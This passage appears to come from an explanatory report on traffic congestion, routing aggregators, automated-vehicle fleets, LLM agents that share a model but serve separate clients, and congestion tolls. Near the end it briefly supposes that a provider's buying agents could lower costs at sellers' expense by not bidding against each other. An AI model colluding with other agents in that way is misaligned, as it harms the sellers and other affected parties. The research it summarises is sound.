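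This app is meant to minimise each client's own travel time, and it fails because it does not account for the effect of its own advice. A better forecast would fix the problem even if the app still ignored the travel times of drivers who don't use it, because it could divide its clients between the roads. More frequent updates would also help. If only a tenth of the clients choose a route between updates, each swing moves a tenth as many cars.

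Such swings can also fade. In an experiment reported in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a new message led nearly all the AI agents to take a road that had been almost empty. Travel times stayed high at first, but the swings became smaller in later rounds.

### Automated vehicles that learn their routes

Automated vehicles could choose routes by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The designer chooses how actions are scored, so simulations of these vehicles can compare objectives directly.

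*Social impact of CAVs* (2024) models fleets of connected automated vehicles that choose routes collectively. Fleets that tried to maximise other people's delay made driving worse for everyone, while altruistic fleets could greatly help the remaining human drivers. Even a modest-sized fleet that minimised its own vehicles' total travel time could leave human drivers worse off.

Wan's theorem gives the opposite result for parallel roads, where a fleet of this kind never slows outsiders down. The theorem assumes that outsiders always take the quickest road. In the simulation, human drivers have different preferences and learn travel times from experience, so some may stay on a road that has become slower.

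The effect also varies from trip to trip. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), automated vehicles that acted in their own interest crowded onto the best routes. Human drivers between some origins and destinations lost time, while others were unaffected or saved time, so a citywide average can hide the losses.

In 2026, Psarou and colleagues in Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków tested whether a different objective could protect human drivers. They first let simulated human drivers learn routes in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France, until their choices settled. Some drivers then switched to automated vehicles, which kept the same trips and learned new routes. Each automated vehicle minimised its own travel time plus β times the delay it caused others.

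With 40 per cent of vehicles automated and β at zero, other vehicles' travel times in Ingolstadt rose by 1.7 per cent. When the automated vehicles also counted delay to others, the increase was 1.1 per cent, and the automated vehicles had shorter trips too. Raising β further could help human drivers more, but it could also slow the automated vehicles and traffic overall.

The two roads with imperfect drivers produce a similar pattern. Suppose 40 per cent of the drivers switch to automated vehicles and the rest keep their previous routes.

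| Weight on delay to others (β) | Traffic on road 1 | Human drivers' average time | Automated vehicles' average time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.650 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.722 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.719 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.727 |

Selfish automated vehicles (β = 0) all try to take the quicker road, which slows down both them and the human drivers. With a moderate β, the vehicles give some weight to other people's time and avoid some of this congestion, so both groups do better than at β = 0. At β = 3, a vehicle gives other people's time three times the weight of its own, and too many vehicles take the slow road.

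In the example, as in the experiments, human drivers do not react to the automated vehicles. If they moved to whichever road was quicker, they would all end up on road 1. Vehicles with β = 1 would still produce the optimum, but their own trips would average 0.859, compared with 0.750 if they were selfish. The finding that considerate vehicles also benefit may therefore not hold once people adjust their routes.

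To reduce the number of extra simulation runs, Psarou and colleagues calculated external delay only for the vehicles whose route choices most affected total travel time. They let the rest minimise their own travel time, and the results were similar.

### When learning fails to settle

Training many vehicles at once is difficult because the best route for each one keeps changing as the others learn. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing how well different training methods handle this problem. It contains 29 real road networks, 28 of them in the Paris region, with realistic patterns of trips. Researchers can set each vehicle's objective to any weighted combination of its own, its group's and everyone's travel time.

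Akman and colleagues tested four leading learning algorithms. Two train each vehicle separately and treat the others as part of the traffic. The other two use information about the whole system during training, although each vehicle later makes choices based only on what it can observe. Despite long training, the algorithms rarely outperformed human drivers. In the later experiments in Ingolstadt and Provins, which are both in the benchmark, the selfish vehicles did better and eventually had shorter trips than the human drivers around them.

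When a fleet's routing algorithms fail to settle, they can affect people outside the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) found that standard algorithms often failed to reach an optimal solution, or needed very long training, even in trivial cases. They argue that training only in simulation is not enough, because there is no accurate model of how people choose routes. But if a company trained its vehicles on real streets, the vehicles' early mistakes would delay other drivers, who would change their own routes in response. The vehicles would then be learning from traffic that kept shifting.

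## AI agents that share a model but serve separate clients

A company can sell one AI model to thousands of clients and run a separate agent for each. These agents may compete for the same roads or computing service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that all send requests to an online service with limited capacity. If too many send requests at full speed, the service slows down for everyone, and the assistants have no way to agree on which of them should send fewer.

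Since one company built all the agents, it is tempting to treat them as one aggregator. In routing theory, they count as one only if three conditions hold:

- A common objective. Every agent tries to reduce the group's total delay, and not just its own client's.
- Joint choice. Something settles the agents' routes together, such as a dispatcher or a rule that gives each agent a different part.
- Awareness of their combined effect. The choice takes into account that the group's own traffic changes travel times.

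AI agents that share a model can still have different objectives, because each takes its objective from its client's instructions. Each agent also typically makes its decision separately and may not know how many other agents face the same decision.

### Copies that all make the same choice

Suppose there are two identical roads, each taking time x to travel when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and copies of one model drive all the cars. If the copies reason alike and all pick the same road, every trip takes 1. An aggregator would send half the cars down each road, and every trip would take 0.5.

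The table shows the effect of removing one condition at a time, both on these roads and in Pigou's example, where the wide road always takes 1 unit of time and the narrow road takes x, the share of traffic using it.

| | Total delay, identical roads | Total delay, Pigou's roads |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No common objective: a dispatcher finds each client's quickest route | 0.5 | 1 |
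| No joint choice: every agent picks the same road | 1 | 1 |
| No awareness: a dispatcher sends everyone down the road that was quicker yesterday | 1 | 1 |

On the identical roads, an even split is both the user equilibrium and the optimum, so agents that care only about their own clients do no harm as long as they spread out. They don't need a dispatcher to do this. If 50 agents each toss a coin, expected total delay is 0.51. On Pigou's roads, spreading out requires some agents to take a road that is slower for their own clients, so a common objective matters too.

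### One sentence of warning

Takahiro Ezaki, Naoto Imura and Katsuhiro Nishinari tested the two-road case with language models in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents, each a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, chose between two identical roads every day. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 when everyone used it, so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone. Each agent saw the rules, its last five trips and, in most versions, a daily message.

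| Daily message | Average travel time | Average share of agents on the busier road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | 73% |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | 63% |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 95 minutes | 97% |

The agents received a one-sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Nearly all the agents then avoided that road, so it stayed almost empty and the next day's message recommended it again. All ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds.

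With no message, agents who had been on the slow road switched, almost everyone ended up on the other one, and the crowd moved back and forth every day. Choosing roads by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than any of the four versions.

Selfishness does not explain the result with the warning. When 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and an agent that switched alone would take 26.4. Day after day, the agents passed up a saving of 69 minutes for their own clients, so the pattern is not an equilibrium and the price of anarchy does not apply to it. In one run, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it made the choice.

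The same warning did less harm to other models. It added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. When Ezaki and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering, its average under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But more reasoning did not always help. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received the tip without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes.

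Every version of the prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the recommended road. But a similar reminder can help. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) simulated 40 agents choosing when to leave for work through a bottleneck that let one car through per minute. Without a prompt to consider that others were adjusting too, the agents tended to leave earlier and earlier to beat the queue. Adding this prompt cut late arrivals from over 40 per cent to 16 per cent, though almost all the agents still left within the same 15 minutes.

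A mixture of messages worked better than giving everyone the same one. In groups of 20, average travel time was 65 minutes when five agents received the tip and warning and the rest received yesterday's times, compared with 71 when all received the times and 95 when all received the tip and warning. About 70 per cent of agents choose the less crowded road when given the times, but only about 4 per cent do when given the warning. If three in ten receive the warning, about half the agents should take each road. The provider in this case only has to make sure that the agents don't all respond alike, and can leave the model and every agent's objective unchanged.

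### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the same game in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. These groups averaged 62 minutes both with yesterday's times and with the tip and warning, about the same as if everyone had chosen a road by coin toss. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it. Of the 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

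Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

With 15 agents, people took the recommended road 91 per cent of the time, and most of them seem to have learned during the game that it stayed clear. Their choices kept the group average well below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the benefit went to them. A client who delegated the trip to an agent would have travelled almost twice as long as a person who chose their own road.

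Outsiders also do better than members when a fleet relieves a crowded road, but in that case the members gain too, whereas the agents' clients got nothing in return for their longer trips. An aggregator controlling the 15 seats could have split them between the roads so that everyone travelled for about 60 minutes. Its clients would have saved 20 minutes each, and the five people would have lost the 16 minutes they gained from the agents' mistake.

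The groups with fewer agents needed more people and tended to fill first, so the people in them may have differed from those in the other groups. Comparing people with agents in the same group is more reliable, because both faced the same traffic. The game also had only two roads, and drivers learned their travel time immediately.

### Whether agents can use the fact that they are copies

An agent that knew the others were copies of it might be able to predict them, which is useful when they need to do the same thing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of people and pairs of language models to name something, such as a letter or a city. When matching answers earned a reward, copies of the same model matched 72 per cent of the time and people 31 per cent. When different answers earned a reward, copies still matched 27 per cent of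 the time and people 4 per cent.

Telling a model that it was playing against a copy changed what it wrote about the other player but had little effect on the results. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure answer. They matched less often when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list many valid answers and choose one at random. Pairing different models also reduced matching, which is useful when agents need to spread out, as on a congested road, but not when they need to meet.

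Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did better than the equilibrium for players who cannot coordinate. Several smaller models did very badly when the two players needed to choose different actions. The instances were labelled Player 1 and Player 2, and the stronger models may have used these labels to choose different actions. In games between teams of two or three agents, most models fell below the equilibrium benchmark once each agent had three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these team games because of the cost.

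Identical agents that choose separately, with nothing to distinguish them, are limited in how well they can divide a task. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when N such agents each choose one of K targets, the probability that they all choose different ones is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N − 1)/K). For two agents and two targets, this limit is one half.

A label removes the limit only if the agents also have a rule for using it. In an experiment where two agents had to collect balls without both reaching for the same one, labelling them "Leader" and "Follower" did not help. Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, and to take the part that matched its role. Across all the tasks, including some where the agents had to take a target together, this raised the success rate to 99.6 per cent,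 from 71.1 per cent when each agent tried to predict the others. Similarly, each agent choosing between two roads could take one if its number is odd and the other if it is even.

Such a rule lets agents choose jointly without a dispatcher or messages. But the agents in these tests all shared the goal of team success. On Pigou's roads, an agent assigned to the wide road by its number would have a reason to ignore the rule, because its own client would arrive sooner on the narrow one.

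### When agents learn from past trips

The Braess network, which has two routes and a shortcut between them, is a better test of agents that serve separate clients because its user equilibrium is worse than the optimum. In a laboratory experiment with 18 people, Amnon Rapoport and colleagues (2009) found that most learned to use the shortcut, which left everyone worse off. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeated the experiment over 40 rounds with 18 agents running GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

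Without the shortcut, nine agents take each route at equilibrium, and each trip costs 300. With the shortcut, all 18 take it and each trip costs 360. Goodyear and colleagues varied how they described past rounds to the agents. They provided either the full conversation so far or a short summary, reported either the agent's earnings or its regret (how much more it would have earned on the best route), and either included or left out how many agents had taken each route.

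| What the agent learned about past rounds | Average number on the shortcut, full conversation | Average number on the shortcut, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Earnings and its own route | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and its own route | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The people in the original experiment averaged 14.8. Summaries and regret helped each agent find the route that was best for itself, which brought the group closer to the bad equilibrium. Without the shortcut, summaries instead reduced the average delay by bringing the split between the two routes closer to even. A provider that improves its agents' memory could therefore reduce total delay on one network and raise it on another.

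Simpler learning software can do better than the equilibrium. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 drivers in a Braess network where travel time is 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum. In Q-learning, each driver keeps an estimate of how long every route takes and usually picks the route with the lowest estimate. After each trip, the driver moves that route's estimate towards the actual travel time, by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

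Since a driver updates only its estimate for the route it took, its estimates for the other routes go out of date. This produced cycles in which average travel time dropped suddenly towards the optimum and then gradually rose back towards 2. With a learning rate of about 0.6, the cycles were short and the average over time was lowest. Nobody directed the drivers, and each tried to shorten only its own trip.

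The arrangement is unstable if a different designer controls each driver. When all the others use a rate of 0.6, a driver does best with a rate of about 0.01, which averages out the noise the others create. Carissimo and colleagues found no common rate that every designer would want to keep. Each designer also had a reason to let its driver learn from other drivers' travel times, and when all of them did so, the cycles disappeared and so did the benefit. A single provider could keep the benefit by setting one rate for all its agents, as long as its clients could not change it. The agents would not need a common objective.

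Different learning speeds also affect who gains. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 Q-learning agents with two starting points in a modified Braess network. When agents from one starting point learned up to five times as fast as the others, they had shorter trips, and the advantage lasted. The network's overall efficiency was about the same as with equal speeds, so the inequality would not have shown up in a measure of total delay.

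Michailidis and colleagues found similar gaps in a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, where the user equilibrium is also the optimum. After a hypothetical new line opened, some combinations of learning speeds kept total delay permanently above its optimal level. They used different learning speeds to represent commuters with unequal time and information, but clients who pay for faster or slower agents could face the same gap.

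### Loyal agents and shared resources

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes two ways delegation can go wrong. A control problem arises when an agent fails to do what its own principal wants. A cooperation problem arises when the agents fail to work well together, even if each does exactly what its principal wants. Either problem can come from a difference in goals or a lack of ability.

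In one example, two automated vehicles each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a passenger and the beach road 2, but sharing the road lowers that value by 3 on the motorway and by 2 on the beach road. Each vehicle is assumed to have the same preferences as its passenger.

| | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3 | 3 | 6 |
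| Vehicle 1 takes the motorway, vehicle 2 the beach road | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Both take the beach road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A loyal vehicle takes the motorway whatever the other one does, because its passenger gets 3 rather than 2 if the other takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other takes the beach road. Two loyal vehicles therefore produce a total of 6, although the total would be 8 if one of them took the beach road. If they took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4, but the vehicle whose turn it was could do better for its passenger by taking the motorway instead.

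Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can amount to nearly all of the welfare the principals could have had, even when every agent is perfectly loyal and competent and the game has only one equilibrium.

Their distinction also helps explain the delays in the routing experiments. The agents that received the warning failed their own clients, because any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching. More competent agents would have reduced that delay. In the Braess network, where all the agents took the shortcut, each served its client as well as it could by acting alone, so more competence would not have helped.

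The same problem arises with resources that can run out, such as fish stocks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in GovSim, a 2024 simulation of such resources, only a small fraction of language models sustained the stock, mostly because they did not work out the long-term effects of taking too much. It also cites Nguyen and colleagues, who got better results by having agents explicitly consider future consequences. Newer models still struggle. In one setting of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which builds on GovSim, eight models achieved 19 to 62 per cent efficiency.

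Willis and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, and told them to be either selfish or collective. In one game, each player takes either a small share of a stock or double that amount, and what remains grows back. The stock recovers fully each round if everyone takes the small share, but is gone after the first round if everyone takes double.

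The temptation to take more grows with the size of the group. Suppose the stock starts at 4 units per player, so a small share is 2 units and a double share is 4.

| Players | Extra taken by one player who doubles their share | Fall in each small share next round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.016 |

Total harm is similar in the small and large groups, but the player who causes it bears a quarter of it in the small group and a sixty-fourth in the large one. Similarly, a small fleet on a crowded road ignores most of the delay it causes.

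Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of higher earners. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low. The simulation models how users might choose agents, and it shows the outcome of imitation but not how quickly it would happen. But it suggests that a provider can't rely on cooperative instructions if clients are free to replace them.

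### Having agents minimise their joint cost

One proposal is for a provider to have its agents minimise their combined cost instead of each client's own. The costs in Goodyear and colleagues' Braess network are enough to calculate the effect, assuming that the provider also coordinates its agents' routes and that every other agent still minimises its own client's cost.

| Agents that minimise their joint cost | Average cost for their clients | Average cost for others | Average over all 18 |
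|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 360 | 360 |
| 9 | 340 | 300 | 320 |
| 18 | 298 | – | 298 |

The proposal works well here. With nine agents, the provider keeps three on the shortcut and sends three down each of the other routes. Its clients gain on average, and outsiders gain three times as much. With all 18, it can reach the optimum by sending two down the shortcut and eight down each of the other routes.

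Like a single fleet, a provider that routes only part of the traffic can leave total delay unchanged, or even raise it, when other drivers fill the road space it frees. And if the agents share an objective but choose their routes separately, they can all end up on the same road.

Clients may also object. At the optimum with 18 agents, the two on the shortcut each face a delay of 200, and the other 16 each face 310. Everyone does better than the 360 they would face without the scheme, but any of the 16 could cut its delay to 210 if it alone switched to the shortcut. With nine agents, the six that avoid the shortcut face 360, the same as without the scheme, while outsiders face 300. Rotating the routes would share the gain, but clients would still be tempted to leave, as they are with a navigation service, or to tell their agents to take the shortcut every time.

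*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) suggests a way to get cooperation without a joint objective. Its agents typically defected in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither does. Showing them a score of how similarly they and their partner behaved could induce them to cooperate. If two agents nearly always make the same choice, each can expect the other to cooperate if it does. This reasoning helps when everyone should do the same thing, such as leaving some of a fish stock, but it can't determine which two of the 18 agents should take the shortcut.

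The provider must also decide how to add up different clients' costs. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even perfectly loyal, capable and cooperative agents can fail to maximise their principals' total welfare if they weight the principals' interests differently from the welfare measure. Suppose one client loses $30 for every hour of delay and another loses $10. Agents that minimise total hours of delay would treat an hour's wait the same for either client, although it costs the first three times as much. If the agents relied on clients to report these losses, each client would have a reason to exaggerate.

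In settings other than traffic, a joint cost can include payments to other people. Agents that buy things for their clients could lower that cost at the sellers' expense by not bidding against each other, as media agencies can.

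## Charging each aggregator for the delay it imposes on others

A toll can make an aggregator account for delay that it would otherwise ignore. The right toll depends on the aggregator's share of traffic, because the aggregator already bears the delay its own vehicles cause one another.

### The efficient charge

Let x_a be the total flow on road a at the system optimum, and x_a^k the part that belongs to aggregator k. Cominetti and colleagues set the charge per unit equal to the difference between society's marginal cost and the aggregator's own:

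(x_a − x_a^k) c_a'(x_a)

With this charge on every road, each aggregator faces society's marginal cost, so none can gain by leaving the optimal pattern.

- A monopolist has x_a^k = x_a and pays nothing.
- An individual user has almost no traffic and pays x_a c_a'(x_a), the full external delay. This is the standard congestion toll.
- Each of K equal aggregators with the same trips has 1/K of the traffic on every road, and pays (1 − 1/K) of the standard toll.

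On Pigou's roads, the optimum puts half the traffic on the narrow road. If two equal fleets control all the traffic, each has a quarter of a unit there. The slope of the narrow road's delay is 1, so the charge for delaying the other fleet is 0.25 per unit of traffic. A fleet's marginal cost on the narrow road is then 0.5 (travel time) + 0.25 (delay to its own vehicles) + 0.25 (the charge) = 1, the same as on the wide road. Individual users would need a toll of 0.5.

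| Who controls the traffic | Efficient charge | Total delay, no charge | Total delay, charge of 0.25 | Total delay, charge of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aggregator | 0 | 0.750 | 0.766 | 0.813 |
| Two equal aggregators | 0.25 | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.778 |
| Ten equal aggregators | 0.45 | 0.917 | 0.783 | 0.752 |
| Individual users | 0.5 | 1 | 0.813 | 0.750 |

If the two fleets pay the standard toll, total delay is the same as if they paid nothing, but they send too few vehicles down the narrow road instead of too many. Daniel and Harback warn against the same mistake with airlines, that of charging them for delay they already take into account.

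### Why a larger company pays less

Suppose the optimum puts 100 vehicles on a road, each additional vehicle delays every other vehicle by a tenth of a minute, and time is worth 50 cents a minute. A lone driver should pay $5. A fleet with 30 of the vehicles should pay $3.50 for each, and a fleet with 80 should pay $1 for each, which looks like a volume discount for the dominant company.

The discount is justified only if the company routes its vehicles to reduce their combined delay. A navigation service that gives each client the quickest route does not do this, so its clients should pay $5 however many there are. A regulator therefore has to know both what each company minimises and how many vehicles it has on each road.

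The discount also gives companies a reason to merge. On Pigou's roads, two equal fleets would pay a total of 0.125 under the efficient charge. If they merged, they would pay nothing, but total delay would still be 0.75.

Toll revenue falls as concentration rises. An aggregator with a share s of a road's traffic pays a fraction s(1 − s) of what the standard toll would raise there, so all the aggregators together pay a fraction 1 − H, where H is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that road. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, point out that a well-known result therefore no longer holds, namely that under certain conditions revenue from the standard toll exactly covers the cost of a road of the best size. Two aggregators that split the traffic equally would pay only half of that cost, and the authority would have to raise the rest in another way, such as a fixed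 fee.

If a company also limits the number of trips to keep its prices up, the efficient charge is lower still and can become a subsidy. In the earlier example of a company that owns the only road into a town, the regulator would have to pay it $4 per traveller to raise the number of travellers from 3,000 to the efficient 4,000.

### Companies that alter their traffic to lower the charge

A regulator who cannot calculate the optimum could apply the formula to current traffic and update the charge as traffic changes. This leads to the optimum if every company takes the charge as given. Brueckner and Verhoef argue that this is an odd assumption about companies large enough to notice the congestion they cause. A company that knows the formula can cut its traffic a little to reduce the charge on the rest of its traffic.

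Their model has two airlines at one airport, but the argument carries over to two fleets on Pigou's roads. If one fleet has y units on the narrow road and the other has z, the first fleet's delay and charges there come to y·c(y + z) + y·z·c'(y + z). Adding a unit raises this by

c + (y + z)c' + y·z·c''

where c'' is the rate at which the slope itself rises. The first two terms are the marginal cost to society. The third is the increase in the charge, which is no loss to society, and it makes both fleets use the road too little. If delay rises at a constant rate, c'' is zero and the fleets cannot gain from manipulation.

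| Delay on the narrow road | Total delay, no charge | Charge follows traffic, and fleets manipulate it | Efficient charge fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.778 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| x² | 0.646 | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| x⁴ | 0.493 | 0.480 | 0.465 |

With x⁴, the shape closest to the functions planners use, manipulation lowers the charge from 0.40 to 0.25 and eliminates about half of the possible reduction in delay.

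A charge fixed in advance at its optimal level avoids the problem because the companies cannot change it by rerouting. But the regulator may have to ask them for the information needed to calculate the charge, and they could misreport their costs.

Brueckner and Verhoef's own solution is to publish a charging rule that companies are free to exploit. The first fleet would pay a total of z·(c(y + z) − c(z)), the delay its traffic adds to the other fleet. The sum of its own delay and its payment would then change by exactly as much as everyone's total delay whenever it adds or removes a vehicle, so it can reduce that sum only by reducing total delay. With c(x) = x⁴, each fleet would pay less than half as much as under the fixed charge. The regulator can add any fixed sum to a company's bill without affecting its routing.

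### One toll for everyone

A regulator may be legally or politically unable to charge competitors different rates on the same road. For this case, Cominetti and colleagues propose a uniform toll equal to a fraction of the standard one. The fraction that gives the best guarantee under their method depends on how steeply delay rises.

| Highest power in the delay function | Fraction of the standard toll | Their limit on the price of anarchy without a toll | Exact worst case without a toll, from later work | Their limit with the toll |
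|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 7.83 | 5.06 | 4.53 |

The toll improves the guarantee, because the limits with it are below even the exact worst cases without it. For cubic delays the improvement is much smaller than it appeared from the original limits, and for degree-four delays the method gives no finite limit even with the toll. Half the standard toll is also a compromise on a particular network. On Pigou's roads it is 0.25, which is exactly right for two equal fleets, too low for individual users and slightly harmful with a monopoly.

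A uniform toll can in fact reach the optimum. Cominetti and colleagues credit Swamy (2007) and Yang and Zhang (2008) with proving that suitable tolls always exist for large players and that a regulator can compute them efficiently. This is possible because the optimum fixes only the total traffic on each road, and it doesn't matter whose vehicles make up that total. On Pigou's roads:

- With fleets of 60 and 40 per cent, a toll of 0.25 leads each fleet to send a quarter of a unit down the narrow road.
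- With fleets of 80 and 20 per cent, the right toll is 0.2. The smaller fleet sends all its vehicles down the narrow road, and the larger sends 0.3 units.
- With one fleet of 50 per cent and individual users making up the rest, the right toll is 0.5. The whole fleet takes the wide road.

The regulator therefore still needs to know the companies' sizes, although they all pay the same rate. The toll must also be a fixed number. Brueckner and Verhoef show that a published formula linking one common toll to total traffic can withstand manipulation when two companies are equal, but that in general no such formula works for unequal ones.

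### Finding the tolls by trial

All of these charges require the regulator to know how delay on each road responds to traffic. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, show that a regulator with a target traffic pattern does not need this knowledge. The regulator sets tolls, observes the flows once traffic settles, and adjusts the tolls.

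On a single congested road, a regulator can easily find the right toll by trial and error. Suppose two equal fleets use Pigou's roads and the regulator wants half the traffic on the narrow one. A toll of 0.5 leaves a third of the traffic there, which is too little, and a toll of 0.1 leaves three fifths, which is too much. Trying values in between soon leads to the right toll, 0.25.

On a network, each toll affects traffic on other roads, so the regulator cannot adjust tolls one by one. Bhaskar and colleagues' method searches over combinations of tolls and possible delay functions. Whenever a trial misses the target, the regulator uses the observed traffic to rule out a whole region of combinations. The number of trials grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method finds tolls that achieve the target, though it may never identify the true delay functions, since different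 functions can produce the same traffic. It can also respect limits, such as a ban on tolls on certain roads or a cap on what any driver pays.

The main result is for individual users, and it extends to large players if there is only one equilibrium. Even on parallel roads with linear delays, the number of trials must grow at least in proportion to the number of roads, which would be slow in a city where each trial disrupts traffic for weeks. Large companies might also behave differently during the trials to influence the final tolls. The regulator has to choose the target traffic pattern first, which is easy if the aim is to limit traffic near schools and hospitals, but finding the pattern with the lowest total delay normally requires knowing the delay functions.

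### Paying fleets to reroute

A regulator could also pay companies to send some of their vehicles on slower routes. In *Incentive Systems for Fleets of New Mobility Services*, Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky (2023) argue that this costs less than paying drivers individually, because a company also benefits when its other vehicles speed up.

In their example, 20 drivers use a route that takes 25 minutes, and the planner wants 15 of them to switch to one that takes 30. At $1 a minute, paying the 15 separately costs $75. If all 20 work for one company, the five who stay save 5 minutes each, so the planner needs to pay the company only $50. This calculation leaves out the slowdown on the second route, which takes 35 minutes after the switch. With that included, the payments are $150 and $125, and the saving from paying one company falls from 33 to 17 per cent.

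In simulations with traffic data from Los Angeles County, payments to companies reduced total travel time by up to 6.9 per cent and cost as little as an eighth of what payments to individuals would. In the model, companies accept any offer that covers their expected loss of time, but a real company could exaggerate how much it would have used the busy route.

### The same rule for any shared resource

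Charging each user for the loss it causes others can also apply to resources other than roads. Economists call the general version the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule. Everyone states what each possible share of a resource is worth to them, and the organiser chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each participant then pays the difference between the value the others could have had without that participant and the value they actually get. In a single-item auction, this is the second-price rule.

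Suppose a computing service has two priority slots. Company A runs many agents and values one slot at $10 and a second at $6. Companies B and C each want one slot, which B values at $8 and C at $5. The total value is highest, at $18, when A and B get one slot each.

- A pays $5. Without A, the others would have had slots worth 8 + 5 = $13, and with A they get $8.
- B pays $6. Without B, A would have had both slots, worth $16, and with B the others get $10.

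A and B each get one slot, but A, the larger company, pays less. B pays $6, the value of A's second use, which B's slot displaces. A's slot displaces C's use, so A pays $5, and its bill leaves out its own unmet demand. Similarly, a large fleet pays a lower toll because the toll leaves out the delay it imposes on its own vehicles.

No aggregator gains by lying about its own values. If A claimed that the second slot was worth $9, it would win both and pay $13 for slots worth $16. It would net $3, compared with $5 if it told the truth.

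Brueckner and Verhoef's rule for two airlines also charges each airline the difference between the other's costs with and without it, but keeps the other's flights fixed. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule lets the others rearrange their use when the payer is absent. On Pigou's roads, two equal fleets would each pay 0.125 under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and half that under Brueckner and Verhoef's. The difference between the two charges does not depend on anything the payer does, so both rules give the same incentive.

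Truth-telling is safe only for participants who act separately. If one operator bid for both A and B, it could withdraw A's claim to the second slot, and B would then pay $5 instead of $6 for the same allocation. Media agencies can save their advertisers money in a similar way. The organiser must also find the best allocation for the whole group, then once more with each participant left out in turn, which takes a lot of computation on a city's road network.

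### Markets among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes that AI agents bid against each other for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. An agent could also pay another to give way. For example, if two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, the one whose client cares less about it could accept a payment and spend it on something that matters more to that client.

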